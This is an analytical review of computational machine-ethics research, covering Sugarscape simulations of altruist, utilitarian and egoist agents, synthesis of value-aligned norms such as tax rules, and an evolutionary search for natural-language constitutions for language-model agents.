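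The program then combines the happiness of the agent making the decision with that of the agents around it:

$$U = s\,h_{\text{self}} + (1-s)\sum_{\text{others}} h.$$

The weight $s$ is the selfishness factor. An altruist has $s = 0$ and ignores itself, an egoist has $s = 1$ and ignores everyone else, and a utilitarian has $s = 0.5$, which gives every agent the same weight.

Suppose an agent could move to a rich cell that two neighbours also want. The numbers are illustrative. Every extent is 1 because the program already adds up a separate score for each agent. The mover is certain to benefit at once, so $c = p = 1$. With $i = 6$ and $d = 2$ now, and $i_f = 3$ and $d_f = 1$ later, its happiness is $(6+2) + 0.5(3+1) = 10$. The first neighbour is certain to lose, and losses are negative, so its happiness is $(-4-2) + 0.5(-3-1) = -8$. The second has only an even chance of losing, since it might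 have gone elsewhere, so its happiness is $0.5\,[(-5-3) + 0.5(-3-1)] = -5$, and the neighbours together lose 13.

An egoist scores this move at 10, an altruist at −13, and a utilitarian at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-13) = -1.5$. Each agent's choice depends on the alternatives. Suppose the agent could also take a poor cell that nobody else wants, or starve, leaving a little more food for the others.

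| Move | Mover's happiness | Neighbours' happiness | Altruist's score | Utilitarian's score | Egoist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rich cell | 10 | −13 | −13 | −1.5 | 10 |
| Take the poor cell | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Starve | −20 | 1 | 1 | −9.5 | −20 |

The egoist takes the rich cell, the utilitarian takes the poor one and the altruist starves. The poor cell has the highest score whenever $s$ lies between 0.04 and about 0.68, so an agent doesn't need $s = 0.5$ to choose as the utilitarian does.

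These agents are act utilitarians, like some of Harsanyi's voters, but their task is easier because they move one at a time and can see where their neighbours already are. The program shuffles the order of moves at every timestep. The researchers still judge the theory as a rule consequentialist would, by how a society fares when everyone follows it.

### Which societies survived

Each society began with 50 diseases and 250 agents, who were divided into three tribes and scattered at random. It ran for 5,000 timesteps, which is at least 50 generations because an agent can live for up to 100 timesteps. Kremer-Herman and colleagues used 500 different starting positions, called seeds, and ran each one under four decision models: utilitarian, altruist, egoist and ordinary Sugarscape greed. The program is deterministic, so any difference between runs from the same seed must come from the decision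 model.

Every kind of society lost many members early on, in what the researchers call the murderous period. Some agents start on barren land, where robbing a neighbour gains them more than any other action. Utilitarian societies recovered quickly and settled at more than three times the average population of the others. Over half of the altruist, egoist and ordinary greedy societies died out. In one passage, the researchers say utilitarian societies survived more than twice as often as the others, and in another, more than three times as often. Extending the runs to 50,000 timesteps barely changed the results, so a society that lasts 5,000 will probably keep going.

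The egoists fail because they kill one another and take food that others need to survive. The altruists' failure is more surprising. They give up food, and sometimes their lives, to spare a neighbour a slight inconvenience, which does little good if the neighbour is equally ready to die for someone else. The scoring rule may also contribute to their failure. An altruist with nobody nearby gives every move a score of zero, including the move to food, so whether it eats depends on how the program breaks ties.

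### A wide range of weights does equally well

Kremer-Herman and colleagues then varied $s$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, giving every member of a society the same value. Kremer-Herman and Gupta ran the same sweep on 100 seeds, for 10,100 societies in all. The table pools some of their results. A society counts as larger if it ended with more than its original 250 agents.

| Selfishness factor $s$ | Weight on self relative to one neighbour | Extinct | Same size or smaller | Larger |
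|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 0 | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.01–0.49 | 1/99 to just under 1 | 1.4% | 0% | 98.6% |
| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51–0.80 | just over 1 to 4 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 4.3 to 5.7 | 5.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 6.1 to 9 | 21.0% | 1.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 10 to 19 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 24 to 99 | 66.7% | 0.8% | 32.5% |
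| 1 (egoist) | others count for nothing | 62% | 2% | 36% |

The survival of all 100 utilitarian societies, at $s = 0.50$, is weak evidence that 0.50 is better than 0.30 or 0.70. Across the other 79 values from 0.01 to 0.80, 104 of 7,900 societies died out, or about 1.3%. If utilitarian societies faced the same risk and the runs were independent, a batch of 100 would have about a one in four chance of no extinctions. The population also stays nearly level until $s$ reaches about 0.80.

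The experiment gives good grounds for rejecting the extremes but hardly any for choosing utilitarianism over the many theories in between. Societies almost always thrive when agents value a neighbour 99 times as much as themselves, and also when they value themselves four times as much as a neighbour. Neither kind of agent treats everyone equally, which utilitarianism in Bentham's sense requires. Common-sense morality, which lets people favour themselves within limits, would probably pass this test too.

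Calling an agent with $s = 0.80$ "80% selfish" also overstates its greed. It gives itself as much weight as four neighbours combined, so if it has more than four, it gives most of the weight to others. Societies start to fail when each agent gives itself more weight than about four or five neighbours combined.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that equal treatment is not the only way for a society to succeed and that mostly altruistic societies do as well as utilitarian ones. Kremer-Herman and Gupta "make no claim that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory". The table strongly supports their more modest finding that societies cope better with too much generosity than with too much greed. Societies at 0.01 to 0.05 ended larger 99% of the time, compared with only 42.4% for those at 0.91 to 0.95.

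### Societies of egoists and utilitarians

A real population is unlikely to agree on one theory, so the researchers also built mixed populations. They varied the starting share of utilitarians from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, with egoists making up the rest, and reused the 500 seeds. With at least 40% utilitarians, more than half of the societies ended larger than they began. With 60%, three-quarters did, and above 80%, success was very likely.

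The researchers identify two turning points as the share of utilitarians grows. At around 40%, population, total wealth and average wealth begin to move towards the levels of an all-utilitarian society. At around 60%, the results also become much less dependent on the starting position. Other measures change more gradually. For instance, how long agents could live on their stores rises steadily with the share of utilitarians.

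The society can tolerate a fair number of egoists, which is encouraging for anyone worried about partial compliance. But it does much better when every agent is moderately selfish than when some are completely selfish. A population of 40% utilitarians and 60% egoists has an average $s$ of 0.80. Slightly more than half of such societies ended larger, compared with 99% of those in which every agent had an $s$ between 0.76 and 0.80. With 60% utilitarians, the average is 0.70 and the figures are about 75% and 99%. Kremer-Herman and Gupta had suspected that two societies with the same average selfishness might fare differently, and these results support that.

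The results describe whole societies, so they do not show whether the utilitarians in a mixed population were poorer or died younger than the egoists.

### More agents or richer agents

Utilitarian societies had more total wealth than the others but less wealth per agent. Which theory did best therefore depends on whether societies should be ranked by total or average welfare, which philosophers have long argued about. If a society has $N$ people and average welfare $w$, the total view ranks it by $Nw$ and the average view by $w$.

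In a hypothetical example, a utilitarian society has 1,200 agents with 60 units of wealth each, and an egoist society has 200 agents with 150 each. The utilitarian society is better on the total view, with 72,000 units to the egoists' 30,000, but the egoist society is better on the average view. A researcher who judged the societies by average wealth alone would recommend egoism, one of the rules that usually destroy a society.

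Both views have well-known problems. The total view can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average view can count the deaths of badly off people as an improvement, which is a problem in Sugarscape. If five agents have 20 units of wealth and five have 100, the average is 60. If the five poor agents die, the average rises to 100, though nobody has gained anything. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found much the same thing at both extremes of $s$, where the poorest agents die almost immediately and the rich survivors push up the average.

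Kremer-Herman and colleagues rightly reply that average wealth excludes dead agents and dead societies. If the average in the example counted the dead as having zero wealth, it would fall from 60 to 50. Their description of utilitarian agents as content with less has weaker support. The 2024 experiment didn't measure contentment, and the agents were trying to gather as much sugar and spice as possible for their neighbourhood.

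Wealth is also only one measure of welfare. Utilitarian agents had less wealth on average, but they lived longer and their stores would have kept them alive for longer. One reason is that wealth was spread more evenly. Another is that the researchers cap the second measure at an agent's natural lifespan, so stores beyond what an agent could eat in its lifetime add nothing. Someone who holds the average view and measures welfare by length of life would therefore favor the utilitarians, whose lead is more robust when the measure is survival than when it is wealth.

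Even death rates are hard to interpret. Kremer-Herman and colleagues report that utilitarian societies had slightly more deaths per head than the others after the murderous period, which they attribute to agents who die for the good of the rest. This is puzzling, because in a population of constant size, longer lives mean fewer deaths per head. Extinct societies may explain part of it, since they have no further deaths and including them as zeros would lower the average. Kremer-Herman and Gupta excluded deaths from old age and found very low death rates in the middle of the range and high ones at the extremes.

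The researchers argue that their measures favour greedy agents, which would make the utilitarian agents' success more impressive. This is true of average wealth, but hardly of total wealth or population. Utilitarian agents are programmed to choose the moves that bring the most resources to everyone nearby, which is nearly the same as maximising the whole society's resources, so their goal is close to the measures they win on. They could still have failed, since what is best for one neighbourhood now may harm the society later.

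### The agents who lose

Some utilitarian agents die because their neighbours' happiness outweighs their own unhappiness when the two are summed. Kremer-Herman and colleagues describe this decision as democratic. With the numbers from the worked example, a utilitarian agent would choose to starve if at least 25 neighbours each gained 1 unit. It might also choose a move that starves another agent for the same reason.

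The researchers acknowledge that this is "unsettling" and a standard criticism of Bentham's theory, but answer that they aim to "evaluate socio-ethical theories as proposed, not as we wish they could be". That is a fair defence of the program, but it does little to support the conclusion that the theory did best, because the scores leave out what the critics object to. If an agent dies so that others can prosper, the population falls by one and may later rise by more. The figures don't record whether the agent accepted its death or whether anyone could justify it to that agent, as Scanlon's standard would require.

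Kremer-Herman and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They say that they implement the theories at a layperson's level and begin with Bentham's because it is simple, not because it is right. They also say that their program captures only a fraction of what he meant by happiness. For example, neither sugar nor spice can represent what a teacher gives society beyond her salary. They also grant that the theory requires agents to predict consequences they may be unable to predict, and to compare things as different as freedom, art and dignity.

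The experiment compares a narrow range of theories. Altruism, utilitarianism and egoism are three settings of one number in the same formula, and all three judge acts by their consequences. The experiment doesn't test a theory that forbids killing whatever the benefit, or one that requires agents to keep promises.

### Temperance on the Sugarscape

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, judges people by their character rather than by the total effects of their acts. In *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (2019), J. A. Lasquety-Reyes extended Sugarscape to include temperance, the virtue of moderating one's appetites. His model follows the PECS framework, which gives agents physical, emotional, cognitive and social sides, and uses a detailed numerical scheme to moderate the desires that arise from them. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call it a tentative first step.

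A temperate agent and a utilitarian may well behave alike, but for different reasons. A utilitarian leaves sugar for a hungry neighbour because the neighbour needs it more, while a temperate agent leaves it because it has had enough, whether or not it can see anyone else. Temperance could therefore be more reliable where agents can't see who else depends on a resource, but it gives them no reason to eat less than they need when a neighbour is starving.

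Success is harder to define for a society of temperate agents. If researchers rank it by population and wealth, they judge virtue by its consequences, which a follower of Aristotle might reject regardless of the results. To compare Aristotle's ethics with utilitarianism directly, Kremer-Herman and colleagues propose a third resource called "nice", which agents would earn by behaving ethically and could trade as goodwill. But someone would have to decide in advance which behaviour earns it. If the program rewards temperance with "nice", temperate societies will be rich in it, but that would not show whether temperance is good.

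### Agents that adjust their selfishness

In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025) let agents change $s$ during their lives. At the end of each turn, an agent works out how long it could survive on its stores. It raises $s$ by 0.01 if that time has fallen since the last turn, and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. The researchers ran fixed and adjustable versions of the three theories on 200 seeds each.

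| Starting theory | Extinct, fixed $s$ | Extinct, adjustable $s$ | Larger, fixed $s$ | Larger, adjustable $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 83 | 61 | 107 | 138 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 13 | 200 | 187 |
| Egoist | 89 | 26 | 110 | 173 |

Adjusting helped the egoists most, helped the altruists somewhat and hurt the utilitarians. Kremer-Herman and Jiang attribute the utilitarians' losses to a steep drop in selfishness during the murderous period. This fits poorly with the earlier sweep, in which societies with a low fixed $s$ nearly always survived. One possible explanation is that an agent's $s$ falls from 0.50 to exactly 0 if its prospects don't worsen for 50 turns, and 0 was the only low value at which societies collapsed.

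Societies that began as egoist settled at an average $s$ of about 0.52, and the researchers take this as a sign that agents reached the utilitarian balance. But their graphs count extinct societies as zeros. If all 26 extinct societies are in that average, the survivors averaged about 0.60. For societies that began as altruist, the same correction raises the reported 0.25 to about 0.36. Both corrected figures are well within the range that did well in 2024, so the agents seem to have moved away from the extremes without converging on equal treatment.

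The fixed theories did better than before. Altruist societies died out in 41.5% of runs, down from 67% in Kremer-Herman and Gupta's experiment, and egoist societies in 44.5%, down from 62%. Both experiments began with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 timesteps. The differences are too large to be explained by the choice of seeds, and the 2025 experiment used a newer release of the software, so changes to the program probably account for much of them. Extreme theories still did badly, but how badly depended on details unrelated to ethics.

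### Changing the society instead of the agents

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski tested a different remedy. They left agents with ordinary Sugarscape greed but gave each one a basic income of one sugar and one spice per timestep, supplied by the simulated environment rather than by other agents. They compared these societies with greedy and utilitarian ones without the income, and made violence more likely by adding a fourth tribe or raising an attacker's theft limit from 2 to 3. The table gives the number of societies, out of 200, that ended larger than they began.

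| Tribes | Limit on loot | Greedy, no income | Greedy, with income | Utilitarian, no income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 127 | 196 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 94 | 175 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 82 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 | 49 | 200 |

In the mildest setting, the income made greedy societies almost as successful as utilitarian ones. An earlier paper from the laboratory had found that greedy agents with an income did better on some measures. A designer who searched only for the best individual rule would miss the option of adding an income, because it changes the society and leaves the agents as they are. This matters because a company or public body that runs a shared system may be able to change the system's terms but not the software that other firms bring to it.

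The income stopped working once killing became more rewarding, and Kremer-Herman and Milkowski conclude that agents in violent surroundings need their own moral reasoning. Utilitarian societies succeeded in all 800 runs, which is the laboratory's best evidence that they are robust. The laboratory did not test whether agents with an $s$ of 0.30 or 0.70 would have done as well.

The laboratory's founders, Gupta and Kremer-Herman, organised a workshop on Sugarscape's unsolved problems at a 2026 conference on artificial life (ALIFE 2026, *ALIFE2026 Program*, 2026). The workshop's description, Digital Terraria Lab's *Open Research Questions in Sugarscape After 30 Years* (2026), lists greed, depression, taxes and basic income among the topics the model has recently been used to study. The combat settings should be among the open questions, because the size of the utilitarians' lead depends heavily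 on how much the modeller lets an agent gain by killing. Without a basic income, the number of greedy societies that died out rose from 71 to 177 out of 200 when the researchers added one tribe and one unit of loot.

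## Computing norms that serve a stated value

The Sugarscape researchers began with a few ethical theories and measured the societies that resulted. In norm synthesis, researchers instead state what they want from a multi-agent system, such as equality or an absence of collisions, and a program searches for norms that bring it about. A norm here is a regulation that a designer or authority gives the agents, not a custom that develops among them.

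### Traffic laws for robots

The early work aimed to coordinate agents and had no moral purpose. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, wanted robots programmed by many people to share a building. They thought it was unrealistic for one person to program every robot, and that robots would get little done if they had to negotiate at every encounter. They instead proposed social laws, which designers settle before the robots start work. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, robots don't meet head-on and don't have to negotiate.

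A social law is a set of pairs $(a,\varphi)$, each forbidding action $a$ in any state where condition $\varphi$ holds. A useful law ensures that every robot can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding robots do. If the law is too loose, robots block one another, and if it is too strict, they can't reach their goals.

One of the traffic laws sends every robot around an $n \times n$ grid on a single loop through all the squares. The robots never collide, but one that wants the square just behind it must travel almost the whole loop, which is 9,999 steps on a 100 by 100 grid. Another law, for robots that can see their neighbours, creates one-way streets with first-come, first-served junctions. Under this law, a trip that takes $n$ steps in an empty building takes about $3n$ if the grid is large and the robots are few. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz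 (1998) later proposed choosing the useful law that restricts agents least.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that their traffic laws work, and noted that the benefit of keeping right is clear without simulating route planning. Finding a useful law by computer is harder. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the system grows, although some restricted cases are easy. Proofs are also harder to find when the goal is an equal society and the outcome depends on chance, so researchers then use simulation.

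### Turning a value into a score

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), Montes and Sierra used simulated societies to find norms that promote moral values. They developed this four-step method further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022).

1. Describe the society by a state $s$ that contains everything relevant about it, such as each agent's wealth.
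2. Write the norms with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and set limits on them. "Pay a tax" becomes "pay a fraction $c$ of your wealth", with $c$ between 0 and 1.
3. Define each value $v$ as a function $f_v(s)$ that grades states from −1 (strongly opposed to the value) to +1 (strongly in its favour).
4. Search for the parameters that produce the best grades.

A set of norms $N$ receives an alignment score, which is the expected grade of the state in which the society ends up. The program estimates it by running the society $K$ times and averaging:

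$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_v(s_{\text{final}})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_v\bigl(s^{(k)}_{\text{final}}\bigr), \qquad N^{*} = \arg\max_{N}\, \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}.$$

The formula on the right has the same form as the rule consequentialist's choice of a rule, with one value in place of the overall good. Because only the final state counts, a society that is miserable for nine steps and equal on the tenth gets the highest score. Montes and Sierra mention the alternatives of averaging over every state along the way or taking the worst one.

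The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 random sets of norms. It picks parents by comparing two sets at a time and keeping the higher-scoring one, then blends the parents' numbers to make new sets. The five best sets survive unchanged into the next generation. Scoring each set takes 500 runs of ten steps, so a generation needs about 50,000 runs even in a very small model.

### The tax model

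Their example is a society of 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the program pays it all back out. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying. Four norms govern the society:

- a tax rate for each group;
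- the share of the fund that each group receives, with the five shares adding up to 100%;
- the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%;
- a fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The search therefore has twelve numbers to choose. Montes and Sierra optimised them for two values. For equality they used the Gini index $G$, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. For fairness they used $p$, the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth:

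$$f_{\text{eq}} = 1 - 2G, \qquad f_{\text{fair}} = 2p - 1.$$

| Value | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth | Chance of being caught | Fine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |

A score of 0.95 for equality means a Gini index of only 0.025, and a score of 0.93 for fairness means that 96.5% of evaders are in the poorest fifth. The program stops searching once a set of norms scores above 0.9, so better sets may exist.

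Suppose five agents, each the average of one fifth of the population, start with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 units. Under the equality norms, if no one evades tax, they pay 2, 8.7, 13, 24.5 and 24.3 units. The total of 72.5 grows to 76.1, and after the payout the agents hold about 23, 38, 51, 65 and 76 units. The gap between the richest and poorest shrinks from 80 to 52 units in one step.

The fairness norms work in a less obvious way, and their fine is smaller. They take a lot from the richer groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and give much of it to the middle groups. The poorest fifth gets 2% of the fund, a tenth of an equal share, so evaders who fall into that group can't leave it.

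Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. The poorest fifth has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members have paid every tax they owed. The fairness function doesn't count them. The search did what that function required, but I doubt many people would call a society fair if it kept 30 honest people poor in order to keep ten cheats poor.

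### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know which of the four norms is doing the work. Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. It is a norm's average contribution to the score over all the combinations of other norms it could join:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{N' \subseteq N\setminus\{n_i\}} \frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(\mathrm{Algn}_{N'\cup\{n_i\},v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{N',v}\bigr).$$

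Suppose a society scores 0.2 with no norms, 0.5 with only a tax, 0.3 with only a fine and 0.9 with both. The tax adds 0.3 on its own and 0.6 when the fine is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The fine adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 when the tax is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the whole improvement from having both norms.

The researchers remove a norm from the tax model by resetting it to a baseline under which nobody's wealth changes: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no chance of being caught and no fine.

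| Norm | Shapley value for equality | Shapley value for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of being caught | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total improvement on the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The fairness column confirms that the shares of the fund punish evaders about as much as fines do. The arithmetic above shows that wealth evens out mostly through the payout, although Montes and Sierra took the equality column to show that this happens mostly when the government collects taxes. Just after paying tax, the five agents hold 8, 21.3, 37, 45.5 and 65.7 units, and their Gini index has fallen only from 0.320 to 0.315. The payout then lowers it to 0.208.

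The Gini index depends on proportions, so taxing everyone at similar rates barely changes it. The shares have a low Shapley value, 0.03, because it measures only how much they improve on a baseline of equal shares, which already reduces inequality strongly once there is tax money to divide. Redistribution itself still matters, since nearly all the gain in equality would be lost if the government kept the money.

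A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. The tax rates scored 0.00 when Montes and Sierra optimised for both values at once, but they point out that a norm can get zero by helping in some combinations and hurting in others.

### Whether two values can share one set of norms

Their other tool measures how well a set of norms serves several values. Values are compatible to degree $d$ under norms $N$ if each of them scores at least $d$, so the highest degree is the lowest score:

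$$d_{\max}(N) = \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}.$$

The degree to which a set of norms makes two values compatible is the lower of the norms' scores for those values. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a degree of 0.1, while scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.5. Montes and Sierra searched for the norms with the highest degree of compatibility, and also for those with the highest combined score. The combined score multiplies the two scores but stays negative if both are negative, so that two failures don't count as a success.

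| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Best found for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Best found for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Best found for the combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Best found for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The baseline that Montes and Sierra published in 2022 suggests that pursuing equality helps fairness about as much as pursuing fairness helps equality. Compared with that baseline, the equality norms raise fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28, and the fairness norms raise equality by 0.26. Montes and Sierra had concluded in 2021 that pursuing equality harms fairness, whereas pursuing fairness helps equality. Fairness looks neglected under the equality norms only because its baseline is so low.

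A more serious flaw is that the combined score can fall when both values improve. Moving from no norms to the equality norms raises the grades for both equality and fairness, but the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26 because the higher equality grade multiplies a fairness grade that is still negative. A search guided by this score could therefore reject a change that serves both values.

The norms chosen for compatibility avoid this problem, but they split the society into two classes, one on either side of 50 units of wealth, with all the evaders in the poorer class. Nobody intended this split, and neither function measures it.

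### Many values and a vote

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) extends the tax model to agents that disagree about values. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest want a larger share of all wealth, the second-richest want to gain from the fund, and the poorest want a low tax rate. The remaining group has no values, so the researchers can see how the values of others affect it.

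The search keeps every set of norms that no other set dominates, instead of merging these aims into one number. One set dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. With two values, the search would keep sets scoring (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8) but drop a set scoring (0.6, 0.6). The agents then vote on the remaining sets.

With equality and fairness alone, the vote selected norms that scored 0.86 and 0.80, and Riad and colleagues report that these did better than Montes and Sierra's. The comparison isn't like for like, because the printed norms catch 92% of evaders, though the model caps this at 50%, and the shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. With all five values, the shares add up to 372%.

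The five-value result also shows that the vote barely reflects the agents' values. The poorest group wanted a low tax rate and got the highest, 71%. Each agent picks a norm at random and votes for the option with the largest number for that norm, so an agent that picks taxes votes for the highest tax on its own group.

### Choosing from a catalogue of norms

Related research selects norms instead of computing them. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar choose which norms to enact from an existing collection, giving priority to those that promote the more preferred values. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) set out an earlier version of the problem, in which a program picks as many norms as it can without breaking the constraints between them, and can also weigh their costs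 and moral values. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach.

According to Montes and Sierra, Serramia's group takes as given which values each norm supports, whereas their own method tests this by simulating the society. The tax model shows why testing can help. Someone filling in a table by hand would surely mark fines as supporting fairness, but might well overlook the division of the fund, which mattered just as much. On the other hand, the selection method used by Serramia's group doesn't require anyone to reduce fairness to a formula, and it can handle a norm that people value for its own sake, such as a ban on torture, regardless of its simulated effects.

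### Who supplies the values and who obeys

A program can optimise a value only after somebody has chosen it and expressed it as a number. Montes and Sierra leave both steps to the system's designer. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* also depended on its outcome measure, but a flawed measure matters more here because the search favours societies that score well, including any that do so only because the formula differs from what people meant by it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learn a society's values from preferences instead of leaving them to a designer.

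Designers using the method also need to know how agents will respond to the norms. In the tax model, 190 agents always pay and ten never pay willingly. Nobody works less, hides money or leaves when the tax rate reaches 72%. Under the equality norms, most evaders end up among the richest agents, so honest agents that could learn would have a good reason to stop paying, and there would then be far more than ten evaders. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on the mix of agents in the society.

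The work on social laws had the same gap. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that the theory assumes agents obey, although obeying a law may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, therefore searched for norms that rational agents would choose to keep, and tested them on simulated traffic. Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025), in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, account for what operators spend on enforcing a norm and what users lose by complying with it, because high costs may drive users away. They proved that limiting the cost of what a norm prohibits does not change the complexity class of the computation.

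### Norms for institutions and rules for agents

Seven of the tax model's twelve numbers (the shares of the fund, the chance of being caught and the fine) are instructions to a government and don't guide ordinary agents' behavior. Even the tax rates are of little use to an agent by itself, because "pay 27% of your wealth" requires someone to collect the money and pay it out. By contrast, one robot can keep to the right without any institution, though it benefits only if others do the same. On the fishing lake, a fisher can follow the rule "take 5 fish", while "confiscate any catch above 5" is a norm for whoever runs the lake.

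Montes and Sierra chose institutional norms because, like the basic income on the Sugarscape, they can be applied without access to the agents' software. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey of systems built from language models, likewise argues that governance should cover how agents interact and are organised, as well as each agent's values. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) instead builds norms into the choices of a single learning agent.

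Montes and Sierra suggest that an agent could also use their method to find the rules for its own conduct that best promote a value. In a large society, the agent would learn little from a score for the whole society. If the richest of the 200 agents split half its wealth equally among everyone, the equality score would rise by about 0.005, which random variation between runs could easily hide. A company that supplied all 200 agents could change the score much more by changing their shared software, but it couldn't set the fines.

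## Searching for written rules for language-model agents

A company can change how all its language-model agents behave by editing their instructions, so researchers can search over those instructions. A program proposes written rules, tests them in a simulated society of these agents, and keeps them if the society scores well. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, February 2026) describes such a search. The program in *MAC* (2026) also writes rules for language models, but it learns them from labelled examples rather than a simulated society.

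Kumar and colleagues define a constitution as a set of natural-language rules, each with a short name, a passage of guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, an agent follows the one with the highest priority. Every agent in the society receives the same constitution.

### Six agents and an Overseer

The society has six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The simulation runs for 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. Three agents must deliver 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three must deliver 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and those around it. Each turn it takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, giving away a resource, stealing or attacking. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time.

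Every ten turns, the Overseer, a part of the program, eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. An agent can therefore save itself by depositing more or by hurting a rival. The Overseer eliminates four of the six agents over the 40 turns, however well they behave.

The program then gives the society a stability score:

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C).$$

- $P$ is productivity, the average completion of the two projects.
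- $V$ is survival, the share of the six agents still alive at the end.
- $C$ is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, with a maximum of 1.

Kumar and colleagues link productivity to utilitarianism and survival to John Rawls's concern for the worst off. But the Overseer kills, on a fixed schedule, whichever agent is doing worst, and no constitution can prevent this. At most two agents survive, so societies without violence always score $0.1 + 0.5P$, at most 0.6, and their scores differ only by how much they build.

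### How the search works

The search starts from a hostile constitution that tells agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. It then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a constitution, usually one of the best so far.
2. Show it to a language model, along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and ask for an improved version. The prompt asks whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right and whether agents are wasting turns.
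3. Run two simulations under the new version and average the results.
4. Add the new version to an archive sorted by score and number of rules, if its place is empty or it beats the version already there.

Three populations of ten constitutions evolve side by side for 30 iterations, and every five iterations the best fifth of each population moves to the next population. A search takes about 180 simulations and costs $50 to $100. Kumar and colleagues say that the search had no explicit guidance towards cooperation. No prompt asked for cooperative rules, but the model received each constitution's conflict rate and a score that fell as conflict rose.

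They compared the winner with the hostile constitution and two others. One consists of three short principles, "be helpful", "be harmless" and "be honest", based on those of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the other in a single attempt. They tested each constitution in ten runs.

| Constitution | Score (mean ± standard deviation) | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
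|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 ± 0.050 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 ± 0.030 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 ± 0.008 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The winner's ten runs include the two used to select it. Those two averaged 0.577 during the search, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.551, which is still far ahead. The search is much less reliable than the best rules it found. Three searches with a single population reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. A designer who ran one small search could have ended up with rules hardly better than "be helpful, be harmless, be honest".

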